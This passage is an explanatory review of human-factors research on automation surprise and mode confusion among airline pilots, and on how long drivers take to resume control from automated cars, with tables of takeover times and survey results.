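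The same weakness in feedback can make a transfer unfair. If ice on the wings or an engine problem is pulling the aircraft to one side, the autopilot may compensate without any sign that its corrections are unusually large. A human copilot would probably mention the problem at this stage. When the autopilot reaches its limit, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to control. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy" transfer of control.

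This explanation fits the incidents well, but the 737 experiment did not separately test the two causes it proposes. All the pilots used the same displays, so we can't tell how many would have noticed the lost glideslope with a better warning, or managed with the same display and better training. The two causes also make each other worse, because a pilot who gets little feedback has few chances to correct her mental model, and with a poor model she does not know where to look for feedback.

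### Looking at a label and understanding it

Recording where pilots look is one way to tell whether they missed a signal or misunderstood it. In an experiment published in 2007, Sarter and two colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The researchers also recorded the pilots' actions and tested their knowledge of the automation. The pilots concentrated more on basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, than on the mode labels.

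Pilots who looked at a label did not always take it in, either. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this result as a warning against treating a glance as proof of awareness or understanding. A pilot may also know about a mode change that she never looked at, perhaps because her colleague called it out. Researchers therefore need to combine eye-tracking with other evidence, such as control inputs or the pilot's own account.

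### How often surprises happen

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases were typical, a pilot would have fewer than one such event every three years.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* reports a similar rate for the narrower problem of mode confusion, about two a year among 145 pilots. Less experienced pilots were more likely to have them. Most occurred in the final stages of flight, and pilots found the vertical navigation modes the most confusing, as the 737 pilots had decades earlier. Both surveys include only what pilots noticed and remembered, so the true rate of mode confusion is probably higher.

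The FAA's 1996 review instead drew on accident reports and confidential reports from crews to identify the main kinds of problem with flight-deck design. Woods and Sarter worked on the review and say it helped them work out what their own findings meant for safety. They came to see the individual glitches as symptoms of poor coordination between crews and automation, and objected to blaming either "human error" or "over-automation" alone.

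The FAA's 2013 review, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, found that surprise was a factor in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents it covered, according to *Automation Surprise*, an online summary by Avi-Go. Pilots who recognise the problem and switch the automation off still have to fly the aircraft well, and errors in manual flying contributed to 60% of the accidents.

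These figures are consistent with the Dutch finding that surprises are rarely serious, because De Boer and Hurts looked at how often surprises led to trouble, while the FAA looked at how often trouble involved a surprise. Suppose a pilot makes 300 flights a year and has three surprises. With two pilots on board, at most about 2% of flights would include one. If 23% of accident flights include one, surprises are far more common on those flights than on flights in general. This doesn't prove that surprises cause accidents, because a difficult approach in bad weather makes both more likely, and investigators look harder for signs of surprise after a crash.

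### Does "loss of awareness" explain anything?

Sarter and Woods attributed most of the problems they saw in their simulator study to a lack of "mode awareness", a pilot's ability to track and anticipate what the automation is doing. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to this kind of explanation in 2004, arguing that "loss of situation awareness" and similar labels only rename the outcome. Saying that a crew missed a mode change because they had lost mode awareness explains nothing if the only evidence for the loss is that they missed the change.

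Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness and related constructs can be measured and that they predict performance. One established method is to freeze a simulator without warning, blank the displays, ask the pilot about the current situation and compare the answers with the facts. This avoids circular reasoning because it measures what the pilot knows before anyone sees how well she copes.

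Sarter and Woods had anticipated parts of both arguments. They described situation awareness as "just a label" for several mental processes, including directing attention and imagining how events will unfold, and wanted researchers to study those processes directly. They also worried that a pilot questioned during a freeze would learn from the question what is important and think of something she otherwise would not have. They preferred to build events into the flight that would reveal pilots' awareness, and to question the pilots afterwards. But this method brings back some of the circularity, because the researcher infers awareness partly from performance.

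Their results for the abandoned takeoff illustrate the dispute. Readers can compare what the 20 pilots understood with what the pilots said they would do.

| | Would disconnect the autothrottle | Did not mention disconnecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how it behaves during takeoff | 3 | 3 |
| Did not understand | 1 | 13 |

Half of the pilots who understood the autothrottle gave the right answer, compared with one of the other 14. Parasuraman and his colleagues would expect this kind of relationship, although in a group this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction about 6% of the time. Three pilots knew how the system worked and still forgot about it, while one got the answer right only because he thought it was standard procedure. Sarter and Woods also judged understanding partly from the pilots' answers about this takeoff, so the two measurements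 were not fully independent.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used a field survey of airline pilots to compare two competing accounts of surprise. The first, a normative model of individual cognition, compares the pilot's understanding with what she should have known. The second treats surprise as part of sensemaking, the continuing effort to work out what is going on, and views the thinking involved as shared across people and instruments. The pilots' answers fitted the sensemaking model well. A survey is a good way to learn how pilots made sense of a surprise, but a worse way to learn what they believed in the minutes before it, when they had no reason to note their beliefs.

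Dekker and Hollnagel are right that the term "mode confusion" is too vague to guide a repair. A pilot who never saw the mode label needs a different remedy from one who saw it and misunderstood it, or one who knew the rule but didn't think of it in time. But Parasuraman and his colleagues have a stronger case for mode confusion than for situation awareness in general, because an aircraft records which mode is active and researchers can compare that record with what the pilot believes. If a researcher asks the pilot which mode is on and she answers wrongly, that is evidence of mode confusion even if the flight lands safely.

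## Controlled experiments on taking over from an automated car

Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments, most of them in driving simulators, on how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. A driver on a motorway may have only a few seconds and nobody to help, unlike a pilot, who usually has a colleague and some spare altitude when the automation surprises her.

### How long drivers take and how long they get

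*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* covers 100 papers from 2010 to 2025. In these experiments, takeover time usually ends when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. The review cites a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

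Traffic accounts for some of that range. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do took over after an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds, and age made no significant difference. But Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers who had been reading took longer than younger ones (4.33 seconds against 3.61).

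The time budget also affects how long drivers take. Wu and colleagues (2024) found a mean takeover time of 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds before trouble and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. A fast takeover may therefore partly reflect the short deadline, so a test with a 3-second budget doesn't show that drivers need only 2 seconds.

Researchers have recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Each row below is one experiment from the same review.

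| Budgets tested | Speed | Mean takeover time for each budget | Budget recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 s | 120 km/h | 2.10, 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
| 4, 7 s | 97 km/h | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 4, 8 s | 110 km/h | 2.28, 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 5, 8, 10 s | 64 km/h | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | At least 8 s |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 60 km/h | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |

These recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in the review's table, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. An experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can show that 7 is better without showing that it is enough. Wan and Wu (2018) tested a much wider range, from 3 to 60 seconds, and considered 10 seconds acceptable.

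*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* divides the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input, during which she must steady the car and carry out the manoeuvre. Across the recommended budgets, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, a total of 8.65 seconds. This is close to the 8.5 seconds assumed earlier for a driver who has been reading. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the average buffer depends on the budgets that researchers happened to test.

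The review recommends that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a suitable buffer. It also proposes that outcomes get worse again if the time budget is far too long. For example, a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This second proposal has less support, and the review offers it as a hypothesis for testing. Under this hypothesis, the decline would come mainly from inefficiency and annoyance, while safety would stay high.

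### A British test of the ten-second rule

United Nations rules give the user of an automated lane keeping system, a Level 3 system for motorways, at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) examined how British drivers use that time. The study recruited 97 people, who each made eight drives in a simulator at either University College London (UCL) or Loughborough University.

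The car drove itself for two to four minutes while participants watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn, using cotton balls. On two of the drives they had nothing to do. The request to take over then came either before roadworks, where they needed to slow down, or as congestion cleared, when they needed to speed up. The researchers asked participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, allowed them 30 seconds, and did not mention the 10-second rule.

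Average takeover times ranged from about 3 to 5 seconds, depending on the activity and the site. Individual times ranged from 0.70 seconds, for someone drinking water, to 24.40 seconds, for someone reading a magazine. Even with nothing to do, a few people took as long as 15 seconds.

Some of the quick takeovers were poor. At UCL, only 12% of drivers stopped playing Tetris and put the phone away, and only 16% stopped the film. For some, the game's music kept playing beside them, and they kept glancing at it or reaching over to switch it off as they drove. But more than 90% of drivers at both sites put the magazine down. Among those doing puzzles, some took over with the pen still in their hand, while others put its lid back on first, which made their takeover time longer.

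The researchers also tracked people's eyes from the request to the end of 30 seconds of manual driving. On average, drivers looked at the road for more than 21 seconds and at the speedometer for less than 2. They looked at the rear-view mirror for about a quarter of a second and the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Five people never looked at a mirror on any drive. This did no harm because neither scenario required a lane change, but these drivers would have been badly prepared to swerve round an obstacle.

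About 17% of the UCL drivers and 10% of the Loughborough drivers did not reach the speed the situation called for. The Department for Transport treats this as a sign that these drivers had not understood why the car had returned control. That is plausible, since the display told them only to take over, but a driver can also understand a speed limit and ignore it.

### What the earlier experiments found

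The British drivers faced no emergency. Earlier researchers had usually put a hazard in the road and asked how late they could warn the driver.

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees do a visual search task while a simulated car drove them along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and didn't need watching. As the takeover request sounded, the car in front swerved away, revealing a crash in their lane. Half the drivers had 5 seconds to avoid it and half had 7. A second group drove the same stretch by hand and got no warning sound.

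Drivers given 5 seconds responded faster but less well than those given 7. On average, they began to brake after 2.06 seconds, compared with 3.10, and to steer after 2.27 seconds, compared with 3.65. They checked their mirrors and blind spots less often, and three of the 15 whose results counted either stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of each group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues thought that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in either group.

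The cars' peak acceleration, a measure of how violently they moved, averaged 6.81 metres per second squared with a 5-second budget and 5.67 with a 7-second budget, a difference too small to be significant in groups of this size. People driving by hand, with 5 seconds to see the crash and avoid it, averaged 2.89. Drivers taking over from automation were therefore rougher on average than manual drivers, even when they had 2 seconds more to react.

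Mok and colleagues (2015), whose time budgets also appear in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, tested an even shorter one. Their simulated car was travelling at 72 km/h when a voice announced that the automation was off, and the driver had control immediately. The driver reached a lane closure on a bend 2, 5 or 8 seconds later. Nine people tried each interval. Six of the nine stayed clear of the cones when they had 2 seconds, and all nine did when they had 5 or 8.

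These drivers had no other task and mostly watched the road, so the result is weak evidence of how someone holding a tablet would do. Nine successes are also too few to show that failures are rare, as are the thirteen safe flights that the BEA compared with Air France 447. The drivers felt less safe and calm with 5 seconds than with 8, averaging 5.2 and 8.7 respectively on a ten-point scale.

After these experiments, 7 seconds became a common time budget in studies of distracted drivers. Later studies weakened the case for using it as a general standard. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported that it might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers, while Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found it suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Researchers have also looked more closely at drivers whom an average doesn't represent well.

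### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the mean

An emergency makes people hurry, which hides some of the differences between them. Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers without urgency. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median driver takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer in those conditions than under time pressure, depending on what else the driver is doing. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take several times as long.

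At UCL, drivers reading a magazine had a median takeover time of 3.5 seconds and a mean of 4.33 seconds. The mean is higher because a few drivers were very slow. Fitting a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for skewed data, to both numbers gives a rough estimate of how many drivers would not yet have touched the controls when the time budget ran out.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted |
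|---|---|
| 4.3 s (the mean) | 37% |
| 7 s | 14% |
| 10 s | 5% |
| 16 s | 1% |

If the car allowed only the mean takeover time, more than a third of drivers would be late. If it allowed 10 seconds, 5% would be late. These times only run to the driver's first input, so a fair budget would also need extra time for the manoeuvre. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for an urgent alarm, because these drivers did not know of any deadline. It also depends on the shape of the curve where there are few data, but a different curve would not make the mean takeover time a safe budget.

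The Department for Transport also found that the longest takeover times tended to come from the same people, whatever they had been doing. Slowness therefore seems to be partly a trait, so a fixed time budget may be more than long enough for most drivers but unfair to a few of them nearly every time. This supports adapting the budget to the driver, provided that the car can identify the slow ones in advance.

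The sample probably left out some of them. It excluded anyone who wore glasses, so nobody had to change from reading glasses to distance glasses before looking up at the road.

### Hands on the wheel and recovered understanding

Getting hold of the wheel is the quickest and least informative part of a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites two experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready in every scenario, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. In one of them, by Zeeb and colleagues (2016), drivers who had been reading or watching a video put their hands back on the wheel as fast as the other drivers did. The Department for Transport notes that they then strayed further from the centre of the lane.

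Drivers take longer to understand the traffic around them than to take back control. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to place the other cars correctly, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast those cars were moving relative to their own. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) found that distracted drivers could switch the automation off fairly quickly but were slow to look at the side mirror and the speedometer.

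Gaze and steering also take time to settle. Drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to normal in a road study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), cited by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). Steering can take longer, as it did in the simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues described earlier.

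| What the driver has recovered | Approximate time | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| A first deliberate input | 3 s on average | Mostly simulators |
| The positions of nearby cars | 7 to 20 s | Videos |
| Normal attention to the road ahead | At least 15 s | Public roads |
| The relative speeds of nearby cars | 20 s or more | Videos |
| Normal steering | Up to 35 to 40 s | Simulator |

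The rows come from different tasks, so they don't describe one driver's progress. Not every transfer needs 40 seconds' notice, either. A driver can hold her lane on an empty, straight road without knowing much about what is behind her, but in heavy traffic she may need to know the speed of the car in the next lane before she can do anything safely.

One explanation for unsteady steering is that automation breaks the normal link between where drivers look and where they steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes this effect and cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues. Drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, which would normally be an advantage. Yet when they took over, they swerved further off course than manual drivers and left themselves less time before a potential collision.

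### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, showed that drivers can watch a hazard and still drive into it. Their three experiments used real cars on a test track, with 106 drivers in total. The drivers supervised automation that worked very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the car in front left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid.

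The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

One explanation is that the drivers looked straight at the object without taking it in, a problem that Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, link to many accidents at junctions. The other is that they noticed the object and expected the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues favour the second explanation, and argue that the drivers did not understand that they had to act. If so, the crashes were a form of mode confusion. The drivers had heard what the automation could not do, but after half an hour of faultless driving they apparently believed otherwise.

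The bag makes the total a little harder to interpret, because a driver might reasonably choose to run over a bag but would be unlikely to choose to hit a stationary car.

Pipkorn (2020) reports a similar result in *The automation effect*. Drivers on a test track supervised an assisted driving system, and a hazard appeared without any warning from the car. A third of them responded late or not at all, and crashed. Some drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and others could take them off, but this made no difference to how many crashed or how early they steered. Victor was one of Pipkorn's supervisors, so the findings are not fully independent.

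In Pipkorn's second experiment, the drivers used automation that they did not have to supervise, and it issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them took over, none crashed, and they drove about as well as they did after driving manually.

Drivers who were free to ignore the road did better than drivers who were supposed to watch it, so inattention may not be the main problem. They learned from the takeover request that the car would not handle what came next, whereas the supervising drivers had to work that out for themselves. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so they do not isolate the effect of the request, but they suggest that a few seconds' notice with a clear instruction can be fairer than continuous supervision without one.

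### Automation that gives up or won't let go

Besides ignoring a hazard, the automation can also fail in the middle of a manoeuvre. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested this in a simulator with 32 drivers and a Level 2 system that reached its limit in a bend. All 32 drivers moved into the oncoming lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. At 100 km/h, a car travels between 33 and 48 metres in that time, which is too far to go without steering in a bend.

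The study's purpose was to help courts decide whether a driver could have avoided an accident. If nobody in the sample could stay in the lane, it is hard to blame an individual driver for leaving it.

The same drivers then experienced phantom braking, in which the emergency braking system brakes for an obstacle that is not there. They could try to override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed. The researchers had given half the drivers the kind of information found in a car's manual. Since only 16 drivers lacked that information, at least nine of those who failed had it.

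Phantom braking left these drivers stuck in transition. They may have known the road was clear and wanted control, but the automation kept braking. Most takeover experiments cannot detect this failure, because the simulated car gives up control as soon as the driver steers or brakes.

### Late answers, no answer and sleep

Drivers may also hear a request and put it off. The Department for Transport cites an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues (2020) in which many drivers glanced at the road after the request and then went back to what they had been doing. This can be sensible when the warning is long, as it was for the driver who finished her e-mail before some roadworks, but it becomes dangerous if a driver misjudges how much time is left. In the British study, the film or game on the phone kept playing after the request, whereas the UN rules require the car to pause anything on its own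 screens.

Absorption in a task can lead to collisions as well as delay a driver's takeover. In an experiment by Marti and colleagues (2022), drivers who read aloud from a scrolling text until an unplanned takeover had more collisions than drivers with no distraction.

But drivers with nothing to do can become drowsy. Miller and colleagues (2015) saw signs of drowsiness in 27% of people who were supervising an automated car, compared with 6% of those watching a video or reading. Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that drivers who had been playing games took over faster than drivers who had been monitoring the road. The British researchers found that drivers playing Tetris took over more slowly than those monitoring the road, perhaps because they had to do something with a handheld phone first. Banning entertainment to keep drivers attentive could make more of them drowsy.

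None of the experiments described here woke a sleeping driver, so their results cannot be extended to one. A driver who is reading when the chime sounds is already alert and mainly needs to redirect her attention. Drowsiness dulls the senses and slows the movements of a driver who has just woken, and she has not seen the road recently. The times in this section are therefore best treated as a minimum for a sleeping driver.

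### Simulators, test tracks and roads

Drivers generally respond faster in real cars than in simulators. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study by Eriksson and others that found this difference, and two studies in which people got faster over repeated rides. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes the comparison, in which the car calmly asked drivers in both settings to "please resume control".

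Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. This comparison exaggerates the difference between simulators and roads, because manufacturers testing automated cars normally employ trained drivers to watch the road, while participants in a simulator may be playing Tetris.

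Pipkorn's test-track drivers also did better than simulator studies would predict, driving almost normally immediately after taking over. Pipkorn thinks the timing of the takeover request explains this better than the setting does. In many simulator experiments, the request and the hazard arrive together, but on the test track the request came first, so drivers had a moment to settle before they had anything to avoid.

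In the British study, results differed between the two simulators, at UCL and Loughborough. Drivers who had been doing nothing took an average of 18.9 seconds to slow down for the roadworks at UCL and 2.6 seconds at Loughborough. Drivers at UCL also wandered out of position far more often. In the roadworks scenario with no other activity, 57% did so, against 21% at Loughborough, although this difference was not statistically significant. Distraction can't explain either gap, because these drivers had no other activity. Some people complained that the steering at UCL felt too light or too stiff. The takeover procedures also differed, because drivers at Loughborough had to say that they were ready and wait for a researcher to give them control.

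Comparisons within one simulator are therefore more trustworthy than the takeover times measured in it. If the same people in the same simulator take longer to resume driving when they are using a phone, the phone is probably responsible. The experiment is less reliable as a guide to whether they would need 4 or 6 seconds on a real motorway.

Nearly all of these drivers also knew that a request was coming. Gold's drivers practised responding to one beforehand, and the British drivers got eight in a single session. Someone who has had no request for months may take longer to recognise the sound and remember what to do. Victor's drivers started relying on the car too much after it had performed well for only 30 minutes, and most experiments are shorter than that.

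Short exposure can also make people unusually cautious. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real Dutch traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The assessors could look away whenever the system was on, but they mostly kept watching the road. A study of such cautious newcomers will find quick, well-informed takeovers, but these may become slower and less well informed once drivers are used to the system.

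The absence of danger is harder to allow for. A driver in a simulator knows that she can't be hurt, so she may respond less urgently to a takeover request and steer more boldly than she would on the road. On a test track she feels the car move, but she trusts the researchers not to put her in serious danger, so she has less reason to brake for something in the road. Some of the drivers who hit the obstacle in Victor's experiment may have been relying on the researchers as well as on the car.

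## Drivers who misread the active mode: road studies and surveys

A takeover request tells a driver that her job is changing. But when the mode changes because she pressed the wrong button or the lane lines faded, the only sign may be a small icon, and in a car with several modes she also has to remember what each one requires of her. Researchers have looked for the resulting confusion by riding along with drivers on public roads and by surveying many more people about what they think their cars do.

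### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, put 16 commuters in a modified Volvo XC90 on a city highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, for about 45 minutes each. All of them regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control. The Volvo had a manual mode, a Level 2 system and a Level 3 system. Participants could switch on Level 2 with one button at almost any time, but had to hold the wheel and supervise. Level 3 was available only on certain stretches, for about eight minutes in each direction. To switch it on when the car offered it, participants held down two buttons on the wheel. They could then let go and stop watching the road.

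In Level 3, a researcher in the back actually drove the car using concealed controls, while another operated the displays. This arrangement, known as a Wizard of Oz study, lets researchers observe how people use a system that nobody has built yet. To leave Level 3, the participant pressed the two buttons again. The car then always returned to manual driving, even if Level 2 had been on before.

| What drivers did | Occasions | Drivers |
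|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Let go of the wheel in Level 2, or tested whether they could | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Did not know which mode they were in after leaving Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper gives both 4 and 15 as the number of drivers in the second row. Four is more plausible, because a later analysis of the same drives found that only five people took any action the situation did not call for.

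The accidental deactivations happened when drivers touched the brake or held the accelerator down for too long. They eventually saw from the display that Level 2 was off, but couldn't work out why, and did it again. One guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

The three drivers who lost track of the active mode after leaving Level 3 did so only at their first takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2. Overestimating the automation is the dangerous mistake, because a driver who wrongly thinks the car is still helping to steer may hold the wheel too loosely.

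Confusion about the current mode is harder to count. On nine of the 11 occasions in the third row, drivers took their hands completely off the wheel in Level 2, perhaps because they thought they were in Level 3. On the other two, their hands hovered beside it as if they were testing the system. Three people held the wheel in Level 3, on 12 occasions that make up almost half of the 26 the study classes as mode confusion. Two of them held it the whole time, and one remarked that they were trying to work out the difference between the two systems. But Level 3 permits a driver to hold the wheel, and someone who doesn't trust the car has a good reason to.

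In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) went back to the recordings to look for causes and found two drivers who got stuck in transition. When the car prompted them to take over, they assumed it had not detected their grip and moved their hands around on the wheel, but the car was waiting for them to press the buttons.

Each participant had used one display on the way out and another on the way back. The researchers had designed the newer one to make the driver's responsibilities clearer, yet they counted 15 cases of mode confusion with it and 10 with the older one. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what drivers already believe about automation. They attribute 24 of the 25 cases to drivers misunderstanding what the systems were for. That is close to saying that drivers confused the modes because they did not understand them, which is the kind of explanation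 Dekker and Hollnagel objected to in aviation.

The displays may have mattered more than this conclusion suggests. Drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 seven times with the newer display and four times with the older one. The older display had a large picture of a hand on the wheel, while the newer one had a small icon. With only five drivers involved, the difference could also be due to chance.

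### Should a car offer Level 3 beside Level 2?

Kim and colleagues argue that some of these errors are inherent in any car with several modes. Level 2 and Level 3 can feel much the same from the driver's seat, although the driver has different duties in each. After a few minutes in Level 3, she may trust the whole car more and let go of the wheel in Level 2 out of habit, even if she knows the mode has changed. A brighter icon would not correct that habit or change the rules by which the car switches modes.

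Kim and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2018), which found more mode errors when driving alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when it stayed in Level 2. The Gothenburg study had no such comparison, so it can't show how many of its errors would have disappeared without Level 3. Kim and colleagues want rules for changing mode that match what drivers expect. Despite the title of their paper, they do not conclude that manufacturers should abandon Level 3.

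If either Level 2 or Level 3 has to be removed, it isn't obvious that it should be Level 3. The confusion after leaving Level 3 never outlasted the first request. These drivers had driven the car for less than an hour, and an owner might learn the rule from one harmless surprise. Removing Level 3 would leave drivers with Level 2, which confuses people even in cars that have nothing more advanced. In Pipkorn's test-track study, drivers who could look away until a takeover request did better than those who had to supervise.

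Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Do I have it?* that a strict limit on the number of modes is also unrealistic, because regulations and manufacturers' strategies vary so widely.

This reply works less well for the drivers who let go of the wheel in Level 2 or kept trying to start Level 3, because several of them repeated the mistake. People learn by trial and error only if they can tell what they did wrong, and the display did not explain why Level 3 was unavailable. Some mistakes are too serious to learn from by making them. The evidence supports making the two levels feel different, and always leaving Level 3 in the same way, more strongly than it supports selling cars without Level 3.

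### After the brake, the wheel and the accelerator

Two people in Gothenburg expected to return to Level 2. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licence holders, mostly in the United States and Britain, to find out what drivers expect more generally. Respondents imagined intervening while the automation was on and said who would mainly be steering, keeping the distance and controlling the speed afterwards. The table gives the share who answered "the driver".

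| Level | What happens | Steering | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Driver presses the brake | 77% | 85% | 87% |
| 2 | Driver turns the wheel | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| 2 | Driver presses the accelerator | 44% | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | Driver presses the brake | 52% | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | Driver turns the wheel | 85% | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | Driver presses the accelerator | 41% | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | Car asks the driver to take over | Over 90% | Over 90% | Over 90% |

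Respondents mostly agreed about the task they had just interfered with but disagreed about the other tasks. Very few chose "I don't know", so the even splits come from respondents giving conflicting answers.

Braking and steering can put the car in different modes because Level 2 usually combines two systems, adaptive cruise control for speed and lane keeping for steering. Braking overrides the cruise control and turning the wheel overrides the lane keeping, so the designer has to decide whether the other system should stay on. Kim and colleagues checked the owner's manuals of nine brands. Braking cancelled the cruise control in all nine, and in five it also cancelled the lane keeping. Turning the wheel cancelled the lane keeping in five brands and the cruise control in none.

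The brands differ partly because some systems take more control of the steering than others. Tesla's system does all the steering, so it switches off when the driver overrides it. Other systems only add a gentle push, which can continue while the driver steers. A driver who changes brands may therefore make the same movement as before and end up in a different mode.

About half of the respondents thought they would control the speed after turning the wheel in Level 2, which is wrong for all nine brands. In the hidden Markov framework, this error is a false alarm. About one in eight expected the car to keep controlling its speed after they braked, which none of the nine brands does. This is the opposite error, a miss, and it is more dangerous.

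Respondents were saying what they expected of an imaginary car, and only 229 of them had used both systems. Brands differ in how they handle steering after braking, so no answer is right for all of them. The question was also about who was "mainly" performing each task, so someone who answered "the driver" may have known that the lane keeping was still gently pushing.

The answers about takeover requests support the rule in the Gothenburg car, which always went back to manual. They also help explain why two drivers got stuck in that car, a Volvo that let them take back control only with the buttons. When respondents were asked how they would take back control and could choose several methods, 73% said they would put their hands on the wheel and only 34% said they would press a button.

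### Feeling in control and feeling responsible

A driver can know which systems are on and still be wrong about her own duties. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Who's in charge?* with 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. The car had a Level 2 system and, in dense traffic, a simulated Level 4 system that locked the steering wheel and offered apps such as YouTube on the central screen. After the participants had driven for about 90 minutes, the researchers asked them who had been in control and who had been responsible.

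Only two of the 20 participants correctly answered that the driver is responsible in Level 2 and the car in Level 4. In general, the more of the driving a system seemed to do, the less responsible people felt. Some found the Level 2 steering so good that they thought they didn't need to intervene. Others felt they were competing with the car for the wheel, and took this as a sign that they could let it steer. Many didn't notice the hands-on-wheel icon until a chime sounded.

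Only two of the 20 drivers answered correctly, but most of the others erred on the side of caution and felt responsible in both modes. Ten gave being in the driver's seat as a reason for feeling responsible in Level 4. A driver who makes this mistake may miss the benefit of Level 4 but is unlikely to crash because of it. "Responsible" also has a legal and moral meaning. One of the Gothenburg drivers insisted that the law made them responsible for everything they did in their car, and someone could believe that while knowing that Level 3 let them look away. The few who felt less responsible in Level 2 are the greater worry, since nobody else was supervising.

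### Confusion in production cars

Drivers also lose track of the mode in production cars. In 2017 Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, published a diary of six months with a Tesla Model S. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, mode confusion was the problem she recorded most often. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever. Several times she meant to signal a lane change, moved the wrong lever, and had to intervene when the car sped up.

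One driver's diary can't show how common such mistakes are. But Endsley knew far more about automation than an ordinary owner and was watching for problems, so ignorance or lack of interest is unlikely to explain her errors.

Two studies filmed or observed other people in the same model. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, analysed video of drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and concluded that the car did not properly help them monitor it. Van der Ploeg and colleagues add that these drivers often thought the car was in one mode when it was in another, although they were alert and keen to stay in control.

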